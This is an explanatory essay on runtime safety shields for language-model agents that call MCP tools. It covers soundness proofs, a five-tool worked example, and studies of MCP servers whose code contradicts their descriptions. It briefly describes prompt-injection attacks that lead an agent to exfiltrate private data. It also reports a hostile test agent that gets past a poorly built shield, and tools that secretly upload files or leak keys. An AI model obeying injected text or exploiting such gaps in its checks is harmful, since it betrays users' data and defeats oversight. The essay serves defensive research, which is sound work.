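# Where a safety shield for a language-model agent gets its knowledge of what tools do

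## Shields, tool calls and why effects must be known

A safety shield is a program that checks each action an automated agent proposes and blocks any that would make breaking a given rule unavoidable. Researchers in formal methods, the part of computer science that proves properties of systems mathematically, first built shields for hardware and then for controllers that learn by trial and error. They now also build them for agents that run on large language models, whose actions are calls to other software, such as requests to read a file, send a message or query a database.

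A shield comes with a proof that the rule will hold, and the proof starts from a small model of what each action does. An engineer can write that model for a valve or a car from measurements. A language-model agent acts through programs that other people wrote and often run on machines of their own, so whoever builds the shield has to find out what those programs do. There is much less agreement about where that knowledge can come from than about the mathematics of shields.

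### Agents, tools and the Model Context Protocol

A language model on its own produces text. In *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, Granados (2026) describes such a model suggesting a list of steps, which the user then carries out by hand by opening the calendar, creating the ticket and sending the email. An agent is a language model with tools, which are programs it can cause to run. A tool call is the agent's request to run a named tool with given arguments, such as `get_weather` with the location "New York". Ordinary software around the model executes the request and adds the result to the conversation. The model produces its next step from the longer conversation, and this repeats until the task ends.

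Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in 2024 as a common way to connect language models to outside software. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of the protocol's development kits, a fourfold increase within the year. The figure is Anthropic's own and counts downloads rather than users, but it makes MCP the obvious case to study.

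*Architecture* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, divides the work between hosts and servers. The host is the application that runs the model and forwards its calls to servers, which are programs that offer tools. The host creates a client for each server to carry messages between them. The protocol's overview gives the example of Visual Studio Code, a code editor that acts as a host and can connect simultaneously to a filesystem server on the user's machine and to the server of Sentry, a software-monitoring service, which runs on Sentry's platform. The host fetches each server's list of tools, merges the lists and gives the result to the model. When the model requests a call, the host intercepts it, routes it to the right server and returns the answer.

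The full conversation stays with the host, and a server has access to neither the conversation nor the other servers. The host is therefore the natural place for a shield, since every call passes through it and a program there can compare each call with everything that came before. The specification also makes the host responsible for enforcing security policies. However, once the host has handed a call over, it has access only to the result that comes back. The servers also come from many different developers. In a blog post on how servers describe their tools, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) observe that users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session.

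### From traffic lights to looking ahead

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) introduced shields for hardware designs that are difficult to verify. A circuit may be too complex, or it may contain a component from another company whose source code the buyer never sees. A shield is a small second circuit that monitors the design's inputs and outputs and overwrites any output that would break one of a few critical properties. This enforces those properties without a proof that the whole design is correct.

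Their example is a traffic-light controller where a highway crosses a farm road. The two roads must never both have green, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green may not move from one road to the other without a phase of red for both. The shield can enforce the first two rules from the current signals alone, but for the third it needs a memory of earlier signals. The designer has to supply these rules but doesn't have to describe what the cars do, because the rules all concern signals that the shield itself reads or sets.

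*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) changed this by applying shields to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards which actions to take. The paper's rules concern the world outside the controller. If a car is heading for a cliff, the shield has to brake early enough to stop it before the edge, and how early depends on how the car responds to its brakes. The shield therefore needs an abstraction, a finite model that groups many real states and actions into a few abstract ones.

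A water tank shows what the abstraction contributes. The tank holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the inlet valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second whether it is open or not. To limit wear on the valve, each new setting must last at least three seconds. Opening the valve at 94 litres is safe for the next second, but the valve must then stay open for three. In that time, 6 litres could flow in and none flow out, which would bring the level to 100. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve at any level above 93 litres.

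The rules don't contain the figure of 93, which can be calculated only after someone supplies the flow rates. If the pipe actually delivered 3 litres a second, the same shield would still allow the valve to be opened at 93 litres, and the tank could overflow.

Alshiekh and colleagues find such limits automatically by turning the rules and the abstraction into a two-player game, in which the environment picks what the shield observes next and the system picks the next action. An algorithm then computes the winning region, the set of all states from which the system can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. The shield permits every action that leads into the winning region whatever the next observation is, and blocks all others. It therefore interferes with the agent as little as the abstraction allows. The game for the tank has 602 states, few enough to solve in advance.

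The proof rules out a violation only while the real tank behaves as the abstraction allows. If the tank does something the abstraction excludes, the construction counts the game as won for the system, because the shield only has to work in environments that conform to the abstraction. Alshiekh and colleagues assume that someone has already built the abstraction. They point out that a faithful and precise model of a physical environment is hard to obtain, and they require only a coarse, conservative one. Their assumption is fair for a tank, because its owner can measure the pipes.

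### Why a list of forbidden tools is not enough

A much simpler guard would be a list of tools that the agent may not use, which needs only names and no model. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), agents today ship mostly with similar defences, namely tool filters and rules about single calls, and have no common way to state a policy that spans several steps.

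Harm often comes from a combination of abilities. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol discuss one that the programmer Simon Willison named the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to communicate with the outside. Language models follow instructions they find in text and cannot reliably tell the user's instructions from an attacker's. Anyone who can place a sentence in a web page or an email may therefore get an agent with all three abilities to read private data and send it out. Researchers have demonstrated the attack using the description of a calendar event, a calendar server and a tool that runs code on the user's machine. Whether a tool such as `search_emails` is safe thus depends on what else the agent can do. A list would have to forbid one of the three abilities outright, and the agent would lose it even for tasks that don't involve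 the other two.

Rules that take the history into account do better. *LEANGUARD* (2026) presents a guard that checks every proposed call against a policy written in Lean 4, a language for machine-checked proofs. The policy can refer to the current state and to past events. On the τ²-bench benchmark, unguarded agents with five Qwen models executed at least 33 calls that the policy forbids. Guarded agents executed none, which is expected because the guard refuses forbidden calls. A second test, which used prompt injections (texts meant to turn the model against its instructions), is more informative. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, and the remaining attacks presumably succeeded through calls that the policy allows.

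A policy about the past can catch a call that is itself a violation. It can catch a call that makes a later violation unavoidable only if the policy's author foresaw the case and wrote a rule for it, as an engineer could work out the 93 litres by hand and make that number a rule. A shield, as Alshiekh and colleagues define it, derives such rules from the model. In *MENTOR*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to language-model agents and count a call as safe if there is still a compliant way to complete the task after it.

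A shield that looks ahead in this way therefore needs more knowledge than a list does. For every tool, the shield's builder has to know what data a call brings in, what it sends out, what it deletes, and what it triggers later.

### What a name and a type leave out

The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the specification's section on tool definitions, lists what a host receives about each tool: a name, a description in ordinary language, and an input schema, which defines in machine-readable form the arguments the tool accepts and their types. Optional parts include a schema for the result and annotations about the tool's behaviour. The specification forbids clients to trust the annotations unless they come from a trusted server.

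The specification gives the example of `get_weather`, a tool described as getting current weather information for a location. Its only argument is a text string containing a city name or zip code. The definition doesn't specify whether the server keeps a record of the request, passes the location to another company or writes anything to disk. Most readers will conclude that the tool only looks something up, and they may well be right, but they can't confirm it from the definition.

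Argument types are even less informative. In the same document, `get_current_time` takes no arguments and returns the server's time. The document's sample call to `create_basket` also has no arguments, but it creates a shopping basket that the server stores. A program that has only the types cannot distinguish the two tools. A third example, `execute_sql`, takes a database query as text and runs it, so the argument type is the same whether the query reads a single row or deletes the table.

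Tool names help a human reader tell `get_current_time` from `create_basket`, but the server's author picks them, and nothing in the protocol requires them to match what the code does. The specification makes recommendations about their length, characters and uniqueness within a server. Some effects also happen without a call. For example, a basket may expire after 24 hours without activity, and the free-text description is the only place where the specification suggests mentioning this.

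### Five tools and one rule

In an invented example, an agent has five tools, and the policy is that nothing leaves the system while private data is in the session. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol mention a similar rule that a host might enforce, which blocks tools that reach outside after a session has accessed private data.

| Tool | Declared effect |
|---|---|
| `read_notes` | Brings private data into the session |
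| `get_weather` | Changes nothing and sends nothing |
| `post_message` | Sends a message outside the system |
| `clear_session` | Removes the private data from the session |
| `queue_digest` | Has the system send the session's contents outside later, at a moment the system chooses |

Here, "session" means the conversation that the host keeps, including the results of earlier calls. In the current revision of MCP, every request is self-contained and the protocol has no session of its own. A server cannot access the host's conversation by itself, so `clear_session` and `queue_digest` require a host that lets them act on it.

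The abstraction records whether private data is present and whether a digest is queued, waiting to be sent. These two yes-or-no facts give four states. Both facts are "no" at the start. A fifth state, "violated", covers every situation in which something has left the system while private data was in the session. This state is permanent because nobody can recall data that has left.

The five abstract states leave out most of what varies between conversations. Two sessions with different notes, lengths and users share a state if the two facts agree. Calls are grouped in the same way. `get_weather` for New York and `get_weather` for Lima are one abstract action, and so are all uses of `post_message`, whether the text is a greeting or a password. Unlike the other tools, `queue_digest` does its sending some time after the agent calls it. That sending is not a tool call, so the shield never checks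 it.

Each entry in the right-hand column of the table is a declaration, a statement about a tool's behaviour that the builder of the shield relies on, whatever its source. The example assumes for now that all five are true, though there is some reason to doubt the one for `get_weather`. Unless the forecasts are stored on the user's machine, a weather service has to receive a location before it can return a forecast, so "sends nothing" can at most mean that the request contains nothing private. Even that would be false if the model took the location from the user's notes.

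## What a tool's description must get right for the guarantee to hold

The proof behind a shield requires a tool's declaration to list every outcome that each call can have. The list may also include outcomes that can't happen. The proof doesn't depend on how likely an outcome is or why it happens. The doubt about `get_weather` is therefore serious only if the tool can do something that its declaration leaves out.

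### The soundness condition

Let *s* stand for a real state, which covers the conversation, the files, the databases and everything else the tools can touch. Let *c* stand for a real call with all its arguments. The abstraction includes a map α, which gives every real state an abstract state α(*s*) and every real call an abstract action α(*c*). In the five-tool example, α(*s*) consists of the two yes-or-no facts, and α(*c*) is just the tool's name. Next(α(*s*), α(*c*)) is the set of abstract states that the model lists as possible results of that action in that state. The abstraction is sound if this holds for all *s*, *c* and *s′*:

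> If the call *c* can take the real state *s* to the real state *s′*, then α(*s′*) is in Next(α(*s*), α(*c*)).

The description must list every result a tool call can have, though it may also list results that never occur. It must also cover changes that no call causes, such as the system sending a queued digest. A simple way to include them is to add an action called "wait", which stands for whatever the system does by itself and which the shield cannot block.

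Alshiekh and colleagues require the abstraction to accept every sequence of observations and actions that the real environment can produce. The step-by-step version of this requirement is more convenient for tools, because a builder can check it for one tool at a time.

Neither version uses probabilities. Cano Córdoba (2025) explains in *Towards Responsible AI* that the game treats the environment as an adversary, so any outcome with a probability above zero counts. The builder therefore needs to know how a tool can fail, but not how often it does.

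Some newer shields work with probabilities, and their guarantees have a similar condition. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) lets an adversary choose the transition probabilities from given sets. Its shield keeps the risk of a violation below a threshold as long as the true probabilities lie in those sets. *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (Baheri and Wei, 2026) estimates the probabilities from an agent's logs but assumes that someone has already listed the possible results of each call. Baheri and Wei note that omitting a possible result from this list breaks the guarantee, though adding extra results is always safe.

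### Why no shielded run can break the rule

The shield allows a call *c* in state *s* only if every abstract state in Next(α(*s*), α(*c*)) belongs to the winning region, here called *W*. Besides soundness, the proof has four premises:

- Every real state that breaks the rule has a forbidden abstract state, and *W* contains no forbidden states.
- The abstract version of the starting state is in *W*.
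- From every state in *W*, waiting leads only to states in *W*, and the agent has at least one allowed call.
- The shield knows the current abstract state.

We prove by induction that the abstract state is in *W* after any number of steps. It starts in *W* by assumption. Suppose it is in *W* after *n* steps. The next step is either a call that the shield allowed or a change that the system made by itself. Every listed result of an allowed call is in *W*, because the shield would otherwise have blocked the call, and every listed result of a change by the system is in *W* by the premise about waiting. By soundness, the abstract version of the real next state is one of the listed results, so it is in *W* too.

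Any real state that breaks the rule has a forbidden abstract state. The abstract states along a shielded run all lie in *W*, which contains no forbidden states, so no shielded run reaches a real state that breaks the rule.

The guarantee depends on the premise about the starting state. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) proves a similar result only for runs that start in winning states, on the ground that nothing can ensure safety from the others. The argument above does not require that an allowed call exist. That requirement is there to keep the agent from getting stuck. Safety and not getting stuck are harder to separate for a car, since a car that receives no new command keeps moving.

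The proof also makes no assumption about how the agent chooses its calls, so the guarantee should still hold if the language model changes. Baheri and Wei tested this in a simulated file system with a scripted agent and six Qwen2.5 agents (three model sizes at two settings each). Without a shield, between 0% and 84.7% of runs ended in an unsafe state, depending on the agent. With the same shield on every agent, none of the 1,050 runs did. This supports the claim that the guarantee doesn't depend on the agent. It is no evidence that a builder can describe other people's tools correctly, because Baheri and Wei wrote the file system themselves and so knew what its tools could do.

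If a violation happens anyway, soundness or one of the four premises must have failed. For a language-model agent, the most likely reason is that a tool did something its declaration left out.

### May-effects, must-effects, preconditions and the frame condition

It is easier to describe what each tool changes and compute Next from those descriptions than to write out Next by hand for every combination of state and tool. *Contract2Tool* (2026) traces this style to STRIPS, a classical planning formalism that represents an action by the conditions it requires and the effects it produces.

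For a shield, it matters whether an effect is possible or certain. A may-effect is a change that a call could cause in some circumstances, and a must-effect is one it always causes when its preconditions hold. The distinction predates language-model agents. *Labelled transition systems as a Stone space* credits Larsen and Thomsen with modal transition systems, which mark each transition as one that may or must be present in the finished system. In *Multi-Valued Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023), may-transitions are possible but need not happen, while must-transitions always happen. Anything that must happen can happen, so every must-transition is also a may-transition, as *Scalable Verification of Strategy Logic through Three-valued Abstraction* (2023) makes explicit.

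Next is computed one fact at a time. If the call has a must-effect on a fact, the fact takes its new value. If it has only a may-effect, both the new value and the old one are possible. If it has neither, the fact keeps its old value. The list contains one state for every combination of these values. Suppose private data is present and no digest is queued. If `clear_session` is certain to remove the private data, the list has one entry, the state with no private data and no queued digest. If it may fail to remove the data, the list has a second entry, the state in which private data is still present and no digest is queued.

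The frame condition is the rule that facts a declaration doesn't mention keep their old values. It is easy to overlook because no sentence in a declaration states it, yet it accounts for most of the content. In the example, five tools and two facts make ten combinations, and the declarations give a change for only three, one each for `read_notes`, `clear_session` and `queue_digest`. The other seven are implicit claims that the tool leaves the fact unchanged. According to the declarations, four of the five tools also send nothing outside at the moment of the call.

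The published models of tools also rely on the frame condition. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) gives a simple model of a tool that sends a document to a recipient, and states that the model applies if no other disclosures occur during the call. *ToolGate* (2026) includes a simplified contract for `ListFiles`, which lists the files in a directory. Before the call, the current directory must exist in the recorded file system. Afterwards, the returned list must match the directory's contents, and the recorded state gains one entry with the listing. A version of `ListFiles` that also sent the listing to another server would satisfy both requirements, since they concern only the recorded state and the returned list. The contract reflects the frame condition only by adding no other entry to the recorded state.

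A precondition is what must be true before a call for its declared effects to hold. For example, `clear_session` might remove all private data only if no other call is still running whose result could arrive afterwards. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* adds a precondition to a tool by removing from its model every transition that starts where the precondition is false, without changing the tool's code. This is sound if something prevents the call in those states, and the shield can do this itself if the abstract state records whether the precondition holds. Otherwise the real tool may still run with its precondition false, and its declared effects must include whatever it might do then.

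### Which mistakes cost safety

An extra may-effect, even a false one, makes the lists longer, which can make a shield stricter but never more permissive. Suppose two models are identical except that one has longer lists. If the agent can stay within some set of states whatever happens under the longer lists, it can also do so under the shorter ones. So as the lists grow, *W* and the set of allowed calls can shrink but cannot gain members.

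If a tool's description omits a may-effect, the list of possible outcomes is missing one that can really happen. If the shield would have blocked the call because of that outcome, it now allows the call, and the proof no longer applies.

For must-effects, the risk comes from declaring too much, because a must-effect shortens the list of possible outcomes by ruling out that the old value remains. If a builder declares that `clear_session` always removes the private data when it sometimes fails, the list lacks a real outcome, and safety is at risk. If the removal is certain but the builder declares it only as possible, the shield stays safe, though it has to assume that the data may still be there unless it can check the session afterwards. A builder in doubt should therefore declare that a change may happen, not that it will.

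*Abstract Model Repair* (2015) gives the general rule behind this. May-transitions are used to prove claims about all runs, such as that nothing private ever leaves, and must-transitions are used to prove that a certain run exists. The roles are reversed for refuting claims. So a blocked call isn't necessarily harmful, since the shield may have blocked it because of an outcome that never actually occurs.

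Such needless blocking comes from the model, not from how the shield is computed. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that whenever their shield blocks an action, the action would risk a violation in at least one environment that fits the abstraction and everything observed so far. Only a more precise model can rule out such environments.

Baheri and Wei's file system shows how unequal the two harms can be. They built several shields from the same 4,000 logged runs of a careful agent, in which the dangerous sequences of calls never occurred. One shield used the estimated probabilities unchanged and so treated outcomes absent from the logs as impossible. It blocked nothing and certified a risk of zero, but an agent that tried to do harm succeeded in all 200 repetitions. Their own shield kept every listed outcome possible wherever the logs had too little data. It blocked 4.2% of the 96 combinations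 of state and action, and the hostile agent never succeeded.

A cruder shield, which blocked every combination that occurred fewer than ten times in the logs, was just as safe but blocked 80.2%. The careful agent still completed 99% of its tasks behind this shield because it rarely needed anything outside its usual path. An agent with more varied work would presumably fail many more of its tasks behind a shield this cautious.

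### The five tools as a game

With all five declarations true, the example from the previous section can be solved. The state is "clean" when there is neither private data nor a queued digest, "private" when there is only private data, "queued" when there is only a queued digest, and "both" when there are both. The agent picks the calls, and the shield has to assume that the system sends a queued digest at the worst possible moment.

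The solution works by elimination. "Violated" is lost by definition. "Both" is also lost because the system can send the digest immediately, while private data is present. The agent could try to call `clear_session` first, but the call isn't guaranteed to come in time.

None of the other three states is lost. In each, the agent can call `get_weather`, which changes nothing. Waiting is also safe, because in "clean" and "private" there is no digest to send, and in "queued" the digest goes out without private data and leaves the session clean. The elimination stops here, and *W* consists of "clean", "private" and "queued". Cano Córdoba cites a classical result that this kind of calculation takes time proportional to the number of states multiplied by the number of actions, so it remains practical for much larger models.

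The shield then looks up each call in a table that gives the next state for each of the 15 pairs of a safe state and a tool.

| Tool | In "clean" | In "private" | In "queued" |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read_notes` | Allowed: private | Allowed: private | **Blocked**: both |
| `get_weather` | Allowed: clean | Allowed: private | Allowed: queued |
| `post_message` | Allowed: clean | **Blocked**: violated | Allowed: queued |
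| `clear_session` | Allowed: clean | Allowed: clean | Allowed: queued |
| `queue_digest` | Allowed: queued | **Blocked**: both | Allowed: queued |

The shield allows 12 pairs and blocks 3. Of the blocked pairs, only `post_message` in "private" breaks the rule at once. The other two, queuing a digest when private data is present and reading notes when a digest is queued, send nothing yet. A guard that checked only whether a call itself broke the rule would allow both, and the digest could then send the notes outside without another call for the guard to block.

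An agent that has read the notes can still post a message if it calls `clear_session` first. An agent in "queued" must wait for the system to send the digest before it can read the notes, because no tool cancels a digest, and there is no limit on how long the system may take. The guarantee covers only the rule, so the agent may follow the rule and still fail at its task.

The host also has to signal to the shield that the digest has left the queue. If it doesn't, the shield can keep treating the session as "queued". This is safe, since every call allowed in "queued" is also allowed in "clean", but the agent could never read the notes again after queuing one digest.

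The digest also shows that stopping an agent isn't always safe. Baheri and Wei give every agent an action called HALT, which hands control to a human, and they assume that it ends safely from every state that isn't already unsafe. That assumption would be false in the state "both", because the system sends the digest whether or not the agent is still running. To use their method here, a builder would have to count "both" as unsafe from the start or make HALT cancel the digest.

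### Effects that depend on arguments or hidden state

So far each tool has been a single abstract action, but a real tool's effects often depend on its arguments. `post_message` might send a message to a colleague on the same system or to a stranger outside. If one abstract action covers all its calls, that action must include every may-effect of any call, and it can include only the must-effects that all calls share. `post_message` then counts as sending outside even when the recipient is a colleague. A finer model would use two abstract actions, one for internal recipients and one for external ones, but it requires a reliable way to tell the recipients apart before the call runs.

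Anand and colleagues use a travel manual to show what happens if a model leaves out a tool's argument. The agent must check a route's distance before booking it, and it may not book a flight if the distance is below 500 km. If the model didn't record which route was checked, one short route would needlessly rule out flights on every route. The agent could also book Toronto–Montreal without checking its distance, because a check of Toronto–Chicago would count for both. The must-effect "the distance is known" holds only for the route that was checked, but the model would apply it to all routes.

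Anand and colleagues therefore keep separate records for each route. They also leave many conditions on arguments out of the game, because an argument can be any text and the game has to be finite. When the agent proposes a call, those conditions are checked by a constraint solver, a program that decides whether a set of conditions on text and numbers can all be true at once.

When a tool's effect depends on its arguments, that dependence can also be recorded in the abstract state instead of the action. Baheri and Wei allow either, but require everything relevant about the arguments to appear in one of the two. In their file system, `delete` is a single action with no path attached, and the state records whether the agent is in the protected directory.

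The builder faces the same choice with hidden state. Suppose `post_message` posts to a channel that an administrator can switch between internal and public, and the abstract state doesn't record the setting. The builder can add it as a third fact, which doubles the number of combinations from four to eight. This helps only if the shield can read the current setting. If it can't, the model must always include the public setting's may-effect.

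Baheri and Wei used logs to try to detect missing facts. They tested whether the next abstract state still depends on the previous one once the current state and the action are known. If it does, the current state leaves out something relevant. With the full set of facts, they found no such dependence in any of the 15 combinations of state and action that had enough data. After they deleted the fact recording whether the agent had obtained confirmation, they found it in 4 of 7. The test covers only combinations that occur in the logs, and Baheri and Wei stress that it can refute a choice of facts but cannot certify one.

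They need this test because they calculate probabilities, which a hidden fact can distort even if the list of outcomes is complete. The soundness condition is weaker and allows hidden facts as long as the list covers the outcomes for every value those facts might have.

`get_weather` poses both problems, because the location "New York" alone doesn't show whether the user typed it or the language model copied it from the notes. Unless the host tracks where each argument came from, a sound description of `get_weather` has to include the possibility that it may send private data outside, and the shield would block it whenever private data is present.

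## Names, schemas and developer documentation

The builder of a shield will usually start with the developer's documentation, because anyone who connects a tool to an agent already has it. But developers write it to help a person or a language model pick the right tool and call it correctly, which doesn't require a complete list of what the call changes. Pan and Hou (2026), in *Agent-First Tool APIs*, point out that MCP is deliberately agnostic about what tools mean and treats each one as a black box. In the protocol's November 2025 revision, even a description is optional, since the schema for tool definitions, reproduced on Docs.rs, requires only a name and an input schema.

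### What names and schemas can settle

A tool's name is mainly useful for looking up the right declaration, but the name alone may not identify the tool. Two servers may each offer a tool named `search`, and the Model Context Protocol specification warns that server names may not be unique either. A shield that stored its declarations under tool names alone could apply the declaration of a local search to a tool that queries a remote service. The set of tools a server offers may also change.

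The builder learns from the input schema which arguments a call can have. Occasionally this is enough to rule out an effect. For example, the schema of `get_current_time` accepts only an empty object, so the tool's arguments can't carry private data to the server. The host can enforce this restriction, regardless of the server's code, by refusing any call that doesn't fit the schema. However, the specification also lets a tool without parameters use a looser schema that accepts any object and therefore doesn't rule out any effects.

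The schema may not cover everything the server receives, because a server can respond to a call by asking for more input. In the specification's example, `get_weather` asks for the user's GitHub username, which isn't in its input schema, and the client repeats the call with the username added. A shield should therefore check the repeated call as a new call. Developers can also mark an argument to be copied into an HTTP header, where network intermediaries can read it. That mark is part of the schema, so the builder can find this disclosure without seeing any code.

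An argument in the schema may also have no effect when the tool runs. For example, a deletion tool might have a `dry_run` argument that should make it list files without deleting them. A builder who relied on the schema would declare that a call with `dry_run` set changes nothing, but if the server didn't implement the argument, the call would delete the files. Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers*, analysed 833 confirmed faults from 473 actively maintained repositories and found that configuration parameters that a server accepts but doesn't enforce were a recurring problem. The 55 server developers who answered a survey had encountered an average of 20 of the study's 27 fault subcategories.

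Output schemas often give the builder a reason to add a may-effect for the data a call brings in. The specification's `list_users` returns a name and an email address for each user, so the builder can declare that it brings personal data into the session. A schema rarely justifies leaving a may-effect out. `get_weather_data` returns a temperature, a humidity and a text string for the conditions, but that string could contain anything. A result can also include free text that the output schema doesn't govern.

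### From a description to a declaration

The maintainers of MCP publish a filesystem server with a tool for moving files. Glama's *move_file*, an entry in a public directory of MCP servers, reproduces the tool's description and code. According to the description, the tool moves or renames files and directories, within or between directories. It fails if the destination exists, and both paths must be within allowed directories. The table sorts these statements into the parts of a declaration and lists the gaps the builder has to fill.

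| Part of the declaration | What the description supplies | What the builder has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | Both paths are within allowed directories; nothing exists at the destination | The source exists; the list of allowed directories stays the same |
| Must-effects | The item is at the destination and no longer at the source | Its contents and permissions are unchanged; a directory keeps everything inside it |
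| May-effects | The call can fail | A failed call leaves both paths as they were; whether there are other reasons for failure |
| Frame condition | Nothing | No other file changes; the server keeps no record; nothing leaves the machine |

These gaps are easy to miss. Glama's review *Move File* rates the same description five out of five for completeness. The score is reasonable for an agent that only has to move a file.

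The code casts doubt on one of the few details the description gives. It checks both paths with a function named `validatePath` and then calls `rename`, a standard Node.js function. Deno, another platform, offers the same function, and according to its documentation, *function rename*, `rename` overwrites any existing file at the new path and raises an error only if a directory is there. The description is therefore wrong about files unless `validatePath` rejects existing destinations.

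Suppose the policy is that no file may be lost. A builder who trusts the description will declare that a call with an existing destination changes nothing, so the shield will allow it and the old file may disappear. The builder could instead make it a precondition that no file exists at the destination, and have the shield block any call that fails this check. Blocking the call is safe even if the description is wrong. If the description is right, the agent loses nothing, because the call would have failed anyway. There remains a small risk that another program creates a file between the check and the call.

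PolicyLayer, which sells a gateway that applies policies to tool calls, classifies `move_file` as reversible based on this description, reasoning that a second move can undo the first. But a second move can't restore a file that the first one overwrote.

Longer documentation can fill such gaps. Glama lists another server whose tool `mv` has a one-line description that doesn't mention overwriting. According to a separate note in the server's code, the tool silently overwrites an existing destination on POSIX systems, such as Linux and macOS, and fails on Windows. A builder who finds the note can record the operating system in the abstract state or include both outcomes.

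### How to read an omission

If the builder treats every unmentioned effect as absent, the shield is safe only when the documentation is complete. Treating every unmentioned effect as possible avoids that risk but has a serious drawback, which is easy to work out from the five-tool example. Suppose each tool keeps its declared effect but may also do anything its entry doesn't exclude. `read_notes` might then send the notes outside, and `post_message` might bring private data in.

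The shield now allows 5 of the 15 pairs of state and tool, down from 12. It still allows `get_weather` in every state, since the tool's entry rules out all changes, and it allows `clear_session` when no private data is present. It blocks `clear_session` in "private" because the tool might send the data outside before removing it. The agent can never read a note. The specification's description of `get_weather` doesn't rule anything out, so a shield using that text would block the weather calls too. The agent could then only clear sessions that contain nothing private.

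Developers could reduce this work by stating what their tools don't change. Pan and Hou propose a field with three values: `read` for tools without side effects, `write` for changes within the caller's own scope, and `commit` for changes that are irreversible or extend beyond that scope. They describe a production system with 85 tools built on their design. The value `read` would make much of the frame condition explicit, though the builder would still have to trust the developer's label. The value `write` doesn't identify which facts may change, which a shield needs to know.

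### How often descriptions and code disagree

The survey in *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) found that many practitioners encounter documentation faults. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured the problem directly in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* by comparing descriptions with code.

They represent a tool *T* as a pair (*D*, *C*). *D* is what the language model can see, which includes the name, the input schema and the description, and *C* is the code. Φ stands for functionality and Ψ for effects on the environment. Each has a claimed version, taken from *D*, and an actual version, taken from *C*. Description-code inconsistency (DCI) is then defined as follows:

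> DCI(*T*) := (Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act) ∨ (Ψ_act ⊈ Ψ_claim)

A tool is inconsistent if its functionality differs from what its description claims, or if it has an effect that the description doesn't disclose. The condition on effects resembles the soundness condition for a shield, since it allows a description to list extra effects but not to omit any. The condition on functionality is stricter, since a tool that does less than its description claims is also inconsistent.

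Shi and colleagues distinguish seven subtypes and illustrate most of them with a tool described as "Search local files by name." The last column of the table adds the part of a shield's declaration that each subtype would make false.

| Subtype | Condition | Example | What it falsifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undeclared functionality | Φ_claim ⊂ Φ_act | Also searches cloud storage | May-effects: one is missing |
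| Overclaimed functionality | Φ_act ⊂ Φ_claim | Searches only local files, though the description includes the cloud | Must-effects: one is false |
| Misclaimed functionality | Φ_claim and Φ_act have nothing in common | Deletes the file | Both |
| Ambiguous functionality | No unique Φ_claim | "Process local files" for a tool that searches | Neither, as there is no definite claim |
| Resource overconsumption | An undisclosed effect costs more than a threshold | Indexes the whole disk first | May-effects, if the policy covers resources |
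| State mutation | An undisclosed effect changes lasting state | Opens the directory's permissions to everyone | May-effects |
| Data leakage | Undisclosed sensitive data goes to an outside recipient | Uploads the query | May-effects |

Overclaiming in a tool's description makes a shield unsafe only if the builder relies on the claimed functionality. A search tool that is described as covering the cloud but skips it may fail the user, but it doesn't break a rule about private data. A more worrying example from the study is a real tool that submits orders to an exchange. Its description says the user must first approve each order at a prompt, but the code submits the order without asking. A shield built on that description would let orders through on the false assumption that a person had approved them.

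Missing may-effects are dangerous more often. Another real tool converts PDF files to text and has "local" in its description, but it uploads the file to an external service. If the session contains private data, a call to this tool could by itself break the five-tool policy. A third tool is supposed to echo a message but also adds a secret key from the server's environment. The shield would still label the session "clean" afterwards and allow `post_message`, which could send the key outside.

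A developer can cause these mismatches by writing a false description on purpose, but they can also arise without an attacker. Shi and colleagues mention outdated documentation and features that changed after the developer described them.

To find such cases at scale, they built a program called DCIChecker. It first finds each tool's description and the function that runs when an agent calls the tool. It then adds the helper functions that this function calls within the same project, up to three calls deep. It also lists calls to sensitive functions, such as those that send network requests or start other programs. It does all this without running the tool.

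A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compares the description with the collected code. It answers one prompt about whether the two are consistent and another about whether they are inconsistent, because language models tend to go along with the way a question is framed. If the two judgments differ, even just on the subtype, the model gets a third prompt to weigh both explanations and decide.

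Shi and colleagues applied DCIChecker to 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. They found that 2,170 tools (11.30%) had no description. One possible reason is that the Python development kit can take the description from a comment in the code, so a developer who omits the comment publishes a tool without a description. DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of the remaining 17,030 tools as inconsistent, which is 9.93% of all tools and 11.20% of those it could check.

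Of the 2,214 servers, 775 (35%) had at least one flagged tool. A host that picked three servers at random would have about a 73% chance of including at least one with a flagged tool. Users don't pick at random, though, and popular servers may be better or worse than the rest. Just 8.27% of the servers accounted for 60.30% of the cases, so a builder who finds one false description on a server has good reason to check its other tools.

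Overclaimed functionality was the most common subtype, at 35.4% of the flagged tools. Undeclared side effects, which cover the last three rows of the table, made up 24.8%, or about 473 tools. The share with a missing may-effect must be higher than 24.8%, because undeclared and misclaimed functionality also count as missing may-effects. Each tool is counted only under its main subtype, so some of the overclaiming tools may also have undeclared side effects.

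### How many inconsistencies the checker misses

To test DCIChecker, two of the authors checked 400 real pairs by hand, and a third researcher settled disagreements. DCIChecker had flagged 200 of the pairs as inconsistent, and 192 of those flags were correct. Of the 200 it hadn't flagged, 5 were inconsistent. It therefore found 192 of the 197 inconsistent pairs in the sample, which Shi and colleagues report as a recall of 97.46%.

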